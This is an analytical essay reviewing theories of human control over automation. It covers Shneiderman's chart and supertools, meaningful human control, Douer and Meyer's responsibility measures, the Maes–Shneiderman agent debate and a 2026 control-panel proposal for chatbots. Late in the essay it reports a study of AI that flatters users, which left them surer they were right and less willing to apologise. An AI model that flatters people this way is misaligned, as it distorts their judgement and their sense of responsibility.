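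In 2020 Shneiderman placed the automatic transmission in the lower right quadrant, with high automation and low human control. A manual gearbox presumably belongs in the upper left, with low automation and high human control. The change from manual to automatic gearboxes therefore follows the diagonal that represents the old single scale, with the driver losing control of the gears as the automation improved.

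He expects the same of other devices. He wrote that tasks can come under greater computer control once the conditions of use become standard, as in an elevator shaft, and that proven designs can have more automation and less human supervision. He thought modest safety features in cars could eventually reduce the need for driver control, with regional centres managing the flow of thousands of vehicles. Yet his goal for 2040, in the same paper, is a car with high human control.

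The two predictions are consistent if control moves from the driver to the staff of the regional centre, or from choosing gears to choosing destinations. Shneiderman could say that drivers who no longer think about gears can better control the journey. That is probably true of gears. But if subtasks are usually automated once the machine is good enough at them, a product stays in the top right only as long as it has other subtasks that people still do better or want to keep.

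### Meaningful human control

Diplomats and lawyers faced a similar problem with weapons that choose their own targets. The campaign group Article 36 introduced the phrase "meaningful human control" in a 2013 report on British weapons, and Liu and Xu recount that by the following year it was central to United Nations talks on autonomous weapons. Most of those involved supported it as an ideal, but they did not agree on what it required, and there is still no accepted definition.

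In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), philosophers at Delft University of Technology, tried to define meaningful human control. Two years before Shneiderman's paper, they argued that higher levels of machine autonomy "can and should be combined with human control". In their view, having a person in the loop is not enough for control. Someone who presses a button by reflex whenever a light comes on is part of the process, but has too little information and too few options to control it.

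Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven started from John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of moral responsibility. In that theory, people are responsible for an action if the process that led to it responds to reasons and is their own. An agoraphobic person who sees that someone in the street needs help but can't bring themselves to go out does not meet the requirement of responding to reasons. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extended the theory from a single mind to people and machines acting together, and derived two conditions for human control.

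The tracking condition requires a system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts around it, in circumstances that might arise as well as those that did. One example is a program that seemed to have learned to tell wolves from huskies perfectly in photographs. It was actually detecting snow, which appeared behind most of the wolves, so it would have labeled a husky in the snow as a wolf. The program was not tracking the difference its users cared about, even when it gave the right answer.

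Under the tracing condition, at least one person involved in designing or using the system must be able to understand what it can do and what effects it may have. The same person must also be able to understand that others may legitimately hold them responsible for the system. Suppose the programmers of a weapon know its limits but assume that the commanders will answer for its use, while the commanders accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon. No one has both the knowledge and the responsibility, so the weapon is not under meaningful human control.

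On this account, the person in control need not be nearby or even be the user. A self-driving car should follow society's traffic rules rather than a passenger's unusual interpretation of them. An airbag would probably also count as under human control, since its engineers understand it and it responds to the relevant facts. Shneiderman puts the airbag at the bottom of his chart because he is thinking of the driver at the moment of the crash.

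The theory also provides the best case I can construct from this literature for control and automation varying separately.

A car that can't deal safely with cyclists may be outside meaningful human control on an ordinary street. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven suggest that the same car could come under such control if the city gave these cars their own lane. The lane would not change how automated the car is.

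In other respects, autonomy makes their conditions harder to meet. They cite Dan Saxon, a former war crimes prosecutor, on what a general would have to consider before using an autonomous weapon. The list includes its accuracy and explosive power, whether it can comply with the law in that place, how much supervision it needs, whether staff could switch it off immediately, whether the enemy could tamper with its software, and how well its operators are trained. A general who sends soldiers also has much to consider, but most of these questions don't arise.

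Meaningful human control does not guarantee good conduct. A commander who knowingly uses a crude weapon for an unlawful attack satisfies both conditions, and is guilty for that reason. The conditions also do not provide a numerical measure for the vertical axis, because they require "sufficient" responsiveness to the "relevant" reasons, and people have to judge what is sufficient and relevant case by case.

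### A measure of a person's share in decisions

Douer and Meyer (2018), two engineers at Tel Aviv University, quantify causal responsibility in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*. Causal responsibility is how much a person actually contributes to an outcome, rather than the duties in their job description or the blame they receive afterwards.

Their measure uses entropy, which in information theory is the amount of uncertainty about a result. A fair coin toss has an entropy of one bit, and a coin that always lands heads has an entropy of zero. The person's share is the fraction of the uncertainty about the action the person and machine end up taking that remains once everything the machine sensed, worked out and selected is known.

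The formula becomes simpler when the machine only gives advice and the person has the final word. If X is the person's choice and Y is the machine's advice, then:

Share = H(X given Y) / H(X)

The share is 1 if the person's choices have nothing to do with the advice, and 0 if the advice completely determines them.

Suppose a machine reads X-rays and reports a fracture in half of them, and a doctor makes the final decision. The doctor follows the machine in 98% of cases, whichever answer it gives. The doctor then also finds a fracture half the time, so H(X) is one bit. The uncertainty that remains after the machine's report is:

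H(X given Y) = −0.98 log₂ 0.98 − 0.02 log₂ 0.02 ≈ 0.14 bits

The doctor's share is therefore about 0.14. If the doctor follows the machine in only 80% of cases, the same calculation gives 0.72.

| How often the doctor follows the machine | Doctor's share |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0 |
| 98% | 0.14 |
| 90% | 0.47 |
| 80% | 0.72 |
| 50% | 1 |

The doctor's share of the responsibility rises much faster than the proportion of cases in which the doctor overrules the machine. Overruling one report in five gives the doctor nearly three quarters of the responsibility. But a doctor who always did the opposite of what the machine advised would have a share of zero, because the advice would still determine every decision.

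### Authority without influence

The main result of Douer and Meyer's model is that the person's share falls as the machine gets better at its job. They proved this for a case in which a person and a machine see different, ambiguous evidence about whether something is a target, and the person decides whether to attack. The proof assumes that the person is rational, knows how reliable the machine is, and agrees with its designers about how bad each kind of mistake is.

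The more accurate the machine, the more its report should change the person's estimate of the odds. The person then needs stronger evidence of their own to justify disagreeing, and such evidence is rarer. As disagreements become rare, the uncertainty that remains after the machine's report shrinks towards zero, and so does the person's share. In the calculations, that share fell below 20% once the machine was more than twice as good as the person at telling targets from other things, and was close to zero once it was more than three times as good.

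The person can always overrule the machine, but a sensible person hardly ever does. Douer and Meyer therefore think that a general demand to keep a human in the loop can be misleading, because it may leave someone with legal responsibility for decisions they barely affect.

In their model, it makes no difference whether an attack needs the person's approval or goes ahead unless the person stops it. These two rules correspond roughly to levels 5 and 6 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale. They acknowledge that this result depends on leaving out time. In practice, the two rules differ whenever the person is slow, distracted or away from the screen.

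People can get the result they want more often while contributing less to it. In *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, Douer and Meyer (2019) calculated the best possible results for people who were poor at a sorting task. They measured accuracy by how well someone could tell the two kinds of item apart, on a scale where 1 is poor and 2.3 is good. With a poor machine, the person's ideal share of the contribution was 69%, and person and machine together had an accuracy of 1.3. With a good machine, the ideal share fell to 12% and the combined accuracy rose to 2.3.

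This finding counts against independence in either sense of control, because as the machine improves, influence over the decision falls and control over the result rises. It doesn't quite prove that more automation means less influence, since it concerns a machine that does the same job better, not one that takes over additional jobs. But Shneiderman's horizontal axis doesn't clearly separate the two cases.

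The exception in the model occurs when the person and the machine's designers disagree strongly about which mistakes are worse. The person should then rely on the machine less, even when it is much more accurate. In one set of calculations, with a machine three times as good as the person, such a disagreement raised the person's share from under 10% to between 40% and 50%. People therefore have more reason to keep their influence over a capable machine when it was designed around someone else's priorities.

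Douer and Meyer's conclusion directly challenges the top right quadrant. They say that as machines overtake people, designers will have to choose between fully autonomous systems and limits on automation. If designers instead keep a person in the loop as machines become more capable, that person may be there only to satisfy a regulation. But in their model, people keep a large share when they contribute something the machine lacks, which suggests a way to avoid this. A camera user does so easily, because only the user knows which picture they want. A doctor who looks at the same X-ray as a more accurate machine has little to add, but one who has also examined the patient may have a good deal to add.

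### The problem of random overrides

A high share can reflect carelessness as well as skill, because the formula counts any variation that the machine doesn't explain as the person's contribution. Suppose the X-ray machine is right in 80% of cases, whichever answer it gives. An expert who overrules it in exactly the 20% of cases it gets wrong has a share of 0.72 and gets every case right. A bored doctor who overrules it in a random 20% of cases has the same share but gets only 68% of cases right, which is worse than the machine alone.

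Something similar happened in Douer and Meyer's first experiment. Sixty students played factory quality inspectors. They judged whether an item was defective from the length of a rectangle on a screen, while a red or green light showed an automated classifier's classification. In three of the four combinations of good and poor inspectors with good and poor classifiers, the students' measured share of responsibility was fairly close to the ideal. But poor inspectors with a good classifier had a share of 46%, nearly four times the ideal of 12%. Their combined accuracy was 2.0, and the classifier's alone was 2.3, so they would have done better to ignore the rectangles and copy the light.

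Douer and Meyer (2023), in *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems*, went some way towards fixing this. For single decisions in the past, they added a separate score for how reasonable the person's action was. It compares the expected value, U, of the action the person took with that of the best action available, given what the person knew:

Reasonability = e^U(action taken) / e^U(best action)

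The score is 1 for the best action and drops quickly towards zero for worse ones. In one example, a machine reports a signal and the person rejects the report. The chance of a real signal is 72% based on the machine's report alone, 1% based on the person's observation alone, and 8% based on both. The signal turns out to be real and the person suffers a loss, but the rejection still scores 1 because it was the right decision on the evidence. A random override would usually score close to zero.

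The reasonability score detects the bored doctor, but someone must first decide what each outcome is worth, and neither score counts that decision. Suppose a senior radiologist sets how cautious the X-ray machine should be, weighing missed fractures against unnecessary plaster casts, and then accepts every report it makes. The radiologist's share under the formula is zero because a setting that never changes has no entropy, even though choosing that setting could affect more patients than years of overruling individual reports.

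## The augmentation tradition and the 1997 debate on software agents

Shneiderman's aim of using computers to make people more capable is about as old as artificial intelligence. The British psychiatrist Ross Ashby coined "intelligence amplification" in the 1950s, the same decade in which other researchers named AI. According to *Calculating Cognitive Augmentation, A Case Study* (2022), Ashby believed that a machine could raise a person's intelligence by helping them make good choices more consistently. Most writers now call this aim augmentation. The two best-known early texts on augmentation are by J. C. R. Licklider, an American psychologist, and Douglas Engelbart, an engineer at the Stanford Research Institute in California.

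### Licklider's division of labour

In *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, Licklider (1960) described trying to record what he did during his working hours in the spring and summer of 1957. About 85% of his "thinking" time went on getting into a position to think. He once spent several hours on calculations to make six sets of measurements comparable, then needed only a few seconds to see what they showed. He also admitted, with some embarrassment, that he often chose what to work on by whether the clerical labour was manageable. He was the only subject, and he hoped he was not typical but feared he was.

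His proposed division of labour follows from these findings. People would set the goals, form the hypotheses, choose the criteria, judge the results and handle rare situations that no program covered. Computers would search, calculate, plot, turn hypotheses into models and test the models against data.

Computers of the time were poorly suited to this because a programmer had to foresee every alternative. Licklider imagined a commander trying to direct a battle with one. The commander would formulate the problem today, spend tomorrow with a programmer, and next week receive a 20-foot sheet of paper full of numbers. Licklider wanted a machine fast enough to help people work out what the question was by trial and error, as they might with a colleague.

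He called this partnership symbiosis and distinguished it from automation. In large computer systems, he had seen operators left with whatever functions engineers had found infeasible to automate, so they were there "more to help than to be helped". Canellas and Haga made almost the same complaint about Level 2 cars 60 years later.

Licklider thought the partnership might last only until machines could think better alone. While it lasted, he expected computers to do some diagnosis and pattern-matching, but with "a clearly secondary status". *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* describes his vision as "co-equal", which overstates the computer's role.

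### Engelbart's system of person and tools

Licklider mostly considered what the computer should do. Engelbart (1962), in *Augmenting Human Intellect*, considered everything that makes a person effective at solving hard problems, and sorted it into four kinds of "augmentation means":

- artifacts, the physical objects people use, including computers
- language, the concepts and symbols in which they think
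- methodology, the procedures by which they organise their work
- training, which makes them skilled enough to use the other three

Engelbart treated a trained person and their language, tools and methods as a single system, and wanted researchers to improve all of it. Someone who grew up without cars or traffic could not drive through a city, even with perfect eyesight and a good car, and could learn to only in small steps that build on one another. Likewise, a powerful computer does little for people who have no suitable way of working with it. Engelbart therefore recommended developing new methods of thinking alongside the new machines. He suggested starting with computer programmers, because improvements in their work would help produce further improvements.

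Engelbart illustrated the idea with an imaginary architect who uses a screen about three feet across to design a building for a steep hillside. The architect enters a six-inch floor slab and twelve-inch concrete walls, watches the structure appear, moves it about five feet and looks at it from the road above. The computer, which Engelbart calls the architect's "clerk", calculates that one window will reflect sunlight strongly onto the road between 6 and 6:30 on midsummer mornings.

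This is a fairly complete description of high automation combined with high human control, written 58 years before Shneiderman's chart. Engelbart's framework also addresses a difficulty the chart leaves open, which is that it gives a camera the same position whoever is using it. Engelbart thought capability belongs to a person together with their tools and training. If so, a product has no fixed amount of human control, and a designer can increase that control by teaching people as well as by changing the product.

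### Two laboratories near Stanford

In *Two computer scientists, two visions*, the journalist John Markoff (2024) traced the split between AI and augmentation to two Pentagon-funded laboratories founded in the early 1960s on either side of Stanford University. John McCarthy, who had coined the term "artificial intelligence", set up one to build a thinking machine within a decade. Engelbart ran the other, which aimed to extend the powers of the human mind.

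The contrast describes aims more neatly than it predicts effects. Markoff points out that making each person more powerful may also mean that the work needs fewer people. Engelbart's clerk takes over nothing the architect wants to do, but it would probably leave less work for whoever used to redraw the plans. The same machine can therefore count as augmentation or replacement, depending on whose job one considers.

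Engelbart's vision reached the public first, through the personal computer. In *Direct manipulation* (part of a retrospective on the Xerox Star, an early office computer), Jeff Johnson and Roberts observed that interfaces with visible objects encourage people to think of a computer as a tool, while those that use ordinary language encourage them to think of it as an assistant or coworker. They wondered which one people would come to prefer.

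### Maes's case for delegation

By the mid-1990s several researchers were building software assistants, and the best known was Pattie Maes of the MIT Media Lab. She and Shneiderman sat on a 1995 conference panel recorded in *Dealing with complexity* (Riecken, Maes and colleagues, 1995), whose subtitle included the phrase "uniting agents and direct manipulation". Two years later they debated in public at two conferences. *Direct Manipulation vs Interface Agents* (Shneiderman and Maes, 1997) contains excerpts from these debates.

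Maes used "agent" to mean software that learns a user's habits and interests, takes the initiative, and keeps running while the user does something else. These programs were far simpler than today's AI agents. One of them, Letizia, tracked what someone read on the web, searched ahead through the links on the current page, and recommended pages they might like. Another, Kasbah, traded second-hand goods. A student could set it to ask $12 for a U2 album, accept no less than $9, sell within two months, and keep the price high until near the deadline.

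Maes thought people would need such help because the web was too large, disordered and changeable to lay out on a screen, and because many new users could not even program a video recorder. She also thought that people with too much to do eventually have to delegate. She argued that a better interface would not remove the need, since people don't want to do some tasks at all. She said she wouldn't fix her car's engine even if the car had a perfect interface for doing it.

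She accepted the drawbacks this comparison implied. A driver who uses a mechanic never learns about engines, but she thought the time to learn other things made up for that. The driver also gives up "some control" over how the mechanic does the job, but not all of it. Users still had to understand what an agent did and be able to bypass it, so the agent also needed a good direct-manipulation interface.

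### Shneiderman's case for predictability

Shneiderman wanted people to understand what was on the screen, predict what the system would do, and take responsibility for the result. According to a 1997 press release from CHI 97, the conference that hosted the second debate, his side held that most people want control and a sense of accomplishment.

Shneiderman illustrated his point with a chart of 4,700 young offenders in Maryland's juvenile justice system, plotted by age and by how long officials took to decide on a treatment plan. The rules allowed 25 days, and many cases had taken much longer. His team at first took some odd lines on the chart for a bug. When they clicked on the points, they found a group of young people from one county, brought in on the same day for possessing narcotics. Shneiderman doubted that anyone could program an agent to anticipate everything a human eye might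 pick out. A member of the audience objected that this was beside the point, because Maes wanted good visual displays too.

Shneiderman and Maes moved closer as the debate went on. Shneiderman conceded "half a point" on software that adapts to its user, provided the adaptation stays "below the table", as when a car engine adjusts its fuel mixture but the pedal works as usual. He also said he favoured more automation if it made users more productive and preserved their sense of control and their responsibility, which is close to his position in 2020. Maes agreed that people should answer for what their agents do. She limited her claims to tasks where a mistake, such as recommending the wrong web page, does little harm, because she expected agents that were always right to be very hard to build. So they had no real dispute about cockpits and nuclear control rooms, where Shneiderman warned that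 operators switch off automation they cannot predict.

Kasbah might qualify for the top right of Shneiderman's later chart. The seller states a goal and some limits and the program handles the steps, much like a thermostat, which Shneiderman counts as a success. Letizia is harder to place there because it acted on a guess about what its user wanted, so the user had given no instruction to check its behaviour against. Much of the remaining dispute was over whether software should act on such guesses.

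Maes also suggested that an autofocus camera was a kind of agent. While she and Shneiderman spoke, a colleague, Alan Wexelblat, photographed them with Shneiderman's autofocus camera. Most of the pictures were blurred because the camera focused on whatever was in the centre of the frame, and Wexelblat, not knowing this, had centred it on a poster behind the speakers. Shneiderman divided the responsibility among himself for not explaining the camera, Wexelblat for using it, and perhaps the manufacturer for giving no warning. The accident supports Engelbart's argument as well as Shneiderman's, since a minute of training would have prevented the blurring.

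Later developments have weakened some of Shneiderman's evidence. He listed several natural-language products that had disappeared from the market and concluded that direct manipulation was "the surviving technology". By 2024 Markoff was describing human language as a powerful interface between people and computers. If Johnson and Roberts were right about how language shapes people's view of a machine, the success of language interfaces has made Maes's picture of the computer more natural to users than Shneiderman's. That success does not resolve his concern about predictability.

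### Horvitz and mixed initiative

Eric Horvitz, a researcher at Microsoft, cited the debate in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999) and looked for a middle way. In a mixed-initiative system, either the person or the software can take the next step. Horvitz built an assistant called LookOut that read the email a user had just opened, estimated how likely the user was to want to schedule a meeting, and then did nothing, asked, or opened the calendar with the details filled in.

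The choice depends on the costs of being wrong. Let p be the probability that the user wants help, B the benefit of acting when they do, and C the cost of acting when they don't, both measured against doing nothing. Acting is worthwhile when p × B is greater than (1 − p) × C, which gives a threshold:

p* = C / (B + C)

Asking adds a third option, which is usually less annoying than an unwanted action but less useful than a wanted one. Suppose the outcomes have these values for the user, on a scale from 0 to 1:

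| | User wants to schedule | User does not |
|---|---|---|
| Open the calendar | 1 | 0.2 |
| Ask first | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Do nothing | 0.4 | 1 |

Asking gains 0.4 over doing nothing if the user wants help and loses 0.3 if not, so it becomes worthwhile when the probability that the user wants help reaches 0.3 / 0.7, or about 43%. Acting gains 0.2 over asking if the user wants help and loses 0.5 if not, so it becomes the better choice at about 71%. LookOut should ask when the probability is between those two thresholds. If the user is concentrating on something else and an unwanted calendar is worth 0 instead of 0.2, the threshold for acting rises to about 78%.

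Horvitz also tried to limit the trouble caused by wrong guesses. When LookOut could not identify a day, it showed the relevant week and left the rest to the user, who could edit or dismiss any suggestion. The user could also start LookOut with a click, stop it from acting on its own initiative, or set the two thresholds. Someone who sets the thresholds influences every later decision, like the radiologist who sets how cautious an X-ray machine should be. But anyone who keeps the defaults, as many people presumably would, relies on Microsoft's view of how annoying an interruption is.

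LookOut would not have fully satisfied Shneiderman, because it kept learning from its user and so might visibly treat similar messages differently from one month to the next. Horvitz studied how long people read a message before they want help, but did not report whether they scheduled meetings any better with LookOut than without it. His framework has lasted nonetheless. Shneiderman credits it with helping lead to Microsoft's later design guidelines, and in 2026 Mutlu, who teaches interaction design at Wisconsin, was still presenting it to students as the foundation for software that takes the initiative.

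### What Shneiderman keeps, drops and adds

Shneiderman keeps the augmentation tradition's central aim, and the words "amplify" and "augment" recur throughout his work. He also shares its interest in skill. Engelbart valued training because it made people better at solving problems, and Shneiderman adds that people enjoy mastery for its own sake.

In 2020 Shneiderman wrote that computers are not "teammates, collaborators, or co-active partners", which rules out Licklider's description of the computer as a colleague and perhaps Engelbart's description of it as a clerk. This changes how the computer is described more than how the work is divided. In Licklider's account, people set the goals and judge the results while the machine does the routine work, and the division is much the same with Shneiderman's "supertools".

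Shneiderman's additions are more substantial. Licklider's and Engelbart's machines mainly handled information and left the person to act on it. Many of Shneiderman's examples act on their own, such as by holding a room at a set temperature or steadying a shaky camera, and he argues that this can increase the user's control. But machines that act can also injure people, so he gives much attention to governance, from safety culture to independent oversight. Engelbart's four means all concern the person doing the work, whereas Shneiderman, in a 2021 essay for *Issues in Science and Technology*, also wanted every robot to have the equivalent of a flight recorder so that people could study its failures.

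### Whether the old quarrel is empty

In 2020 Shneiderman wrote that arguing about artificial intelligence versus intelligence augmentation now seemed like arguing about "iron horses vs horses". The comparison is a little unfortunate because locomotives replaced many horses, but he is right that the debate is outdated when it comes to techniques. A phone camera uses AI algorithms to give its owner better pictures, and there is no point in asking which tradition it belongs to. Horvitz had shown in 1999 that an agent and a direct-manipulation interface could work in the same program.

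In his 2021 essay, Shneiderman looked back on the debates with Maes and granted that both views had value, but called it "dangerous" to start from machine autonomy. For example, to help older people after a meal, he would rather build a small dishwasher into or beside the dinner table than have a robot carry the plates to the kitchen, because he thinks the robot would erode their agency. Maes's point about the car engine applies here too, since someone with bad arthritis may just want the plates gone.

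Other researchers still divide the field this way. Fischer (2024), in *A Research Framework Focused on AI and Humans*, distinguishes between a framework for replacing people and one for empowering them. *Participatory AI* (2025) makes the same distinction and objects that even recent calls for augmentation treat people as end users instead of letting them help design the systems. *Designing for Work with Intelligent Entities* (2024) notes that, by Shneiderman's account, most of the field does not share his view of AI as a tool.

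Researchers can keep using a distinction long after it has stopped mattering, so its use is only modest evidence that the debate continues. The dinner table example is better evidence, because the two aims lead to different machines there. The remaining dispute is over which tasks people should keep, and whether they or the designers should decide.

### Maes in 2025

In 1995, Maes told *WIRED* that people would question who was responsible for an agent that bought something its owner didn't want, but that "we won't be able to live without them". Reece Rogers reported in *AI Agents Are Here. How Much Should We Let Them Do?* that she was as optimistic as ever about personal automation when the magazine called her again early in 2025.

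She was much less happy with the people building it. She called some engineers "extremely naive" about how people and computers interact, and said their recklessness could bring on another AI winter, a period when interest and funding collapse. In 1997 Shneiderman had complained that the organisers of a conference on agents refused to include sessions on supervising them. Maes made a similar complaint in 2025, telling Rogers that developers had optimised agents as engineering but "not at all" for human design. The agents were still easy to trick, and their users trusted answers they should have doubted.

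## Supertools and the case against treating AI as a teammate

In the 1997 debates, Shneiderman objected mainly to software that users could not predict. He has since also objected to the way people talk about such software. In 2020 he asked designers to stop portraying AI systems as autonomous teammates and to describe them as powerful appliances and remotely operated devices. His general name for what they should build is "supertools".

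A supertool is a highly automated product that a person directs and that extends that person's abilities. *Hitting the Books*, an excerpt from Shneiderman's 2022 book *Human-Centered AI*, lists examples ranging from microscopes and bulldozers to web search and Google Maps. The Bloomberg Terminal, a system for following financial markets, is probably the clearest example. More than 300,000 users pay $20,000 a year for it. Its windows stay where the user puts them, and clicking in one brings up related information in the others. The terminal gathers far more data than a trader could, but the trader decides what to buy.

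Some of the listed examples do not fit the definition. An ordinary microscope is hardly automated, and he puts the pacemaker in the low-control half of his own chart, though he counts it among "supertools or active appliances". The examples are alike in that they do not imitate people.

### Four pairs of metaphors

In the book, Shneiderman sets out four pairs of metaphors for designers. In each pair, one metaphor reflects what he calls the science goal of AI research, to build software that sees, thinks and acts like a person, and the other reflects the innovation goal, to build products that people find useful. The Human Factors and Ergonomics Society's *Book Review* (2022) notes that the pairs overlap considerably and that he always prefers the useful product to the human-like one.

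| Human-like aim | Shneiderman's alternative | Example | What the designer does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligent agent | Supertool | Music recommender with sliders | Lets users see and change what shapes the recommendations |
| Teammate | Tele-bot | Da Vinci surgical robot | Gives a surgeon precise control of instruments from a console |
| Assured autonomy | Control centre | Air traffic control | Shows staff what is happening and what will happen next, and keeps a record |
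| Social robot | Active appliance | Cash machine | Shapes the machine around the task instead of the human body |

*Why we need human-centered AI* (The Next Web, 2022) describes sliders and checkboxes for narrowing a search in an online shop. An agent would instead infer the customer's taste and act on it. The same algorithm could work behind both designs, so the choice is mostly about whether customers can correct its guesses.

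Shneiderman's most useful example for tele-bots is a failed design, in which one team's rescue robot sent its operators text messages describing what its camera was "seeing". A photograph or video would have given them more information, and sooner. Unlike a human scout, a robot does not have to report in words, and Shneiderman thinks the teammate metaphor leads designers to overlook such advantages.

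Assured autonomy means establishing in advance that a machine will behave properly on its own. Shneiderman wants systems that people can understand, predict and control, with an audit trail that lets an investigator find the step that went wrong. The two approaches are compatible because a hospital can test its pumps thoroughly and still have staff watch them.

Cash machines look nothing like bank tellers, and few customers mind. Boston Dynamics, famous for its humanoid robots, also sells Stretch, a robot that moves boxes efficiently without resembling a warehouse worker. According to HFES, Shneiderman grants that social robots can entertain people and perhaps keep older people company. He seemed more sceptical in a 2024 lecture. When an audience member looked forward to affection and love from AI, he replied that he did not think AI would be effective at emotional or social support.

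In the same lecture he called supertools "super powers" and tele-bots "tele-actions", so he is not strongly attached to the names. The design choices in the last column of the table matter more.

### The argument from responsibility

His case against teammates has three premises and a conclusion:

1. People and computers differ in kind.
2. Only people can be responsible for what a computer does.
3. Designs that present a computer as a person blur that responsibility.
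4. Designers should therefore build tools that people visibly control.

To argue that people and computers differ in kind, Shneiderman contrasts computers' databases and superhuman sensors with human passion, empathy and intuition, and holds that only people have intentions. But a difference in kind does not determine how people and computers should work together. A guide dog differs in kind from its owner and has no legal responsibility, yet the two make a good team and nobody is confused about who is responsible for the dog.

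He writes that no legal system holds computers liable and that he expects this to continue. He approves of the US Air Force's decision to call its drones "remotely piloted" instead of "unmanned", because the name makes clear that a pilot is responsible. The law could change, since it already holds companies liable even though they aren't people. But unlike a company, a computer has no money or directors that a court can reach, so making it liable would probably let whoever was actually responsible avoid liability.

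The argument therefore depends mostly on the psychological claim about blurring. Clifford Nass and his team at Stanford showed that people respond socially to computers designed to be like humans. Shneiderman calls it "Nass's fallacy" to infer from this that designers should make computers social. Nass later concluded, with his student Victoria Groom, that robots "fail as teammates", because people expect them to fill a human role and react badly when the robots can't. Shneiderman also thinks chatbots should not call themselves "I".

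*A systematic review and meta-analysis of psychological and behavioural responses* gives the claim some support. It pools studies comparing how people treat artificial agents and other humans. People generally saw the agents as having fewer social attributes. But the difference in how much responsibility they assigned disappeared when they dealt with the agent in real time instead of imagining it, and the difference in perceived agency disappeared when they communicated through a computer instead of face to face. Chatbot conversations happen in real time and through a computer, so users may well treat a chatbot much as they would a person. Calling the chatbot a tool would not alter those conditions, so changing the metaphor may have little effect.

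Shneiderman (2026) cited a study in *Science* by Myra Cheng and colleagues on AI that flatters its users in *155th NOTE on Human-Centered AI*, a March 2026 message to his mailing list. People who received flattering answers became more convinced that they were in the right and less willing to apologise. This is evidence that AI can weaken people's sense of responsibility, but this was responsibility for how they treated other people, and the cause was flattery, which could also come from a program that has no name and doesn't call itself "I".

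Shneiderman argues more convincingly in his 2021 essay that people who depend on automation must be able to anticipate what it will do, because they are the ones responsible. This argument doesn't depend on whether users mistake the machine for a person. It is unfair to hold people responsible for outcomes they could not foresee, so a designer who expects users to answer for a machine should make it predictable to them. The argument therefore counts against an unpredictable machine even if it looks like a tool, but not against a talking machine whose users can tell what it will do.

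### A control panel for ChatGPT

Shneiderman applied his approach to language models in a keynote on 23 March 2026, at a conference on how people search for information. He set out the proposal the next month in a short paper, *Control panels to clarify user intent with Large Language Models* (Shneiderman, 2026). He complained that ChatGPT, Claude and similar products present a blank box and offer little guidance. He reported that ChatGPT has 25 built-in styles, but that most users don't know about them and so are unlikely to ask for one.

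His mock-up keeps a box for typing a request, such as a coming-of-age story about a teenage boy in Seattle in 1960. Below it are four lists of options to tick:

- goal, such as fiction, a speech or a résumé
- style, such as academic or humorous
- tone, which can be anything from authoritative to mystical
- format, such as bullet points, a dialogue, a limerick or a sonnet

The design relies on people finding it easier to recognise an option than to recall one. Users could then revise the typed request or choose from further panels suited to their needs. AI would set the defaults and recommend options. Shneiderman models the design on websites for booking restaurants, flights and hotels.

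The comparison with booking sites is limited. A restaurant needs to know the date, time and party size, and a form can include a field for each. No form can list everything a writer might want in a story, so the writer still has to describe most of it in the typed request. The options also affect the answer's style more than its accuracy. Someone who ticks "Resume" and "Concise" could get a concise résumé that includes a job they never held.

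The panel also falls short of Shneiderman's own definition of direct manipulation, because ticking "Mystical" does not show the user what the model will write. A version that rewrote a sample sentence whenever the user changed an option would come closer.

He believes the panel would remove the suggestion of a human-like agent, make it clearer that users are responsible for the results, and lead more of them to attempt ambitious tasks. He reports no test of these predictions. If the reply still began with "I", it would probably still suggest an agent.

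People already get a fair amount of control from a blank text box. Shao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale*, analysed 249,834 real conversations and found that human-led work was the most common pattern. Users set their level of control through how they wrote and followed up their prompts, and conversations about high-stakes tasks were nearly twice as long as those about ephemeral ones. A panel would probably be most useful to people who don't know what they can ask for, and less useful to those who already revise their requests.

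### Shah's reply about the hammer

Before the keynote, Shneiderman wrote to Chirag Shah, an information scientist at the University of Washington, that any computer is "just a tool (or a supertool)". Shah agreed that computers are tools but thought "just a tool" might understate how AI systems affect people. He replied that a hammer does not reshape what its users believe they know, reduce their motivation to learn, or shift credit for knowledge in ways that obscure who is accountable. He thought AI systems do all of this, because companies deploy them as if they had agency. He added that "supertool" captured the point well and that he wished he had used the word.

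So the two men hardly disagree about vocabulary. Shah's *Oil and Water* (2025) had already rejected "copilot" and "teammate", and argued that true collaboration between people and AI makes no sense because AI has no needs and nothing at stake. He wanted interfaces that clearly separate a person's sense-making from an algorithm's pattern-matching. Part of his case is out of date. He described AI as delivering answers in milliseconds with no process behind them, but AI agents now work on a single task for hours.

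Shah's explanation of the harm is more doubtful than his description of it. In *On Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, a review of the 2022 book, the philosopher Andrada warned that people who can do more with a device have sometimes outsourced an ability instead of extending it. Her example was satellite navigation, which can weaken people's sense of direction. Companies don't market satnavs as colleagues, and Shneiderman lists Google Maps as a supertool. A tool can therefore change what its users know and can do without being presented as a person.

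A student who ticks "Academic" and "Paragraphs" in the control panel is clearly responsible for the resulting essay, but may have learned nothing from it. At the conference, Shah presented AI systems as educational scaffolds, which support learning instead of bypassing it. Such a system might ask the student for an outline before offering any text, rather than deliver a finished essay in a chosen tone.

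Shah also suggested a design competition for a search interface that is useful and "measurably better for learning than a blank prompt window". The control panel would be an obvious entry, but I doubt it would win on how much people learn, because having more control over the answer doesn't give users more reason to think about the question.

### Automation as a counterpart

In *On Autonomy and Meaning in Human-Automation Interaction* (2023), Shadan Sadeghian and Marc Hassenzahl, who study interaction design at the University of Siegen in Germany, reject the idea that designers can keep advanced automation a tool. They argue that automation has limited agency of its own, and that people instruct, supervise or help it as a counterpart rather than act through it as they would a hammer.

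They illustrate this with a typewriter. An ordinary typewriter affects how an author writes, but the author never feels that the machine is writing the book. An autonomous typewriter would produce its own text, which the author could edit. Editing is different work from writing, so the machine would change the author's job instead of making it easier, and the author might not feel responsible for the result.

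On their account, the sense of a counterpart does not come from a human-like face or voice. They cite a study of adaptive cruise control, which adjusts a car's speed to the traffic ahead. The system had no personality and left most of the driving to the driver. Drivers felt supported by it, but they also felt that the car had become separate from them, and driving meant less to them.

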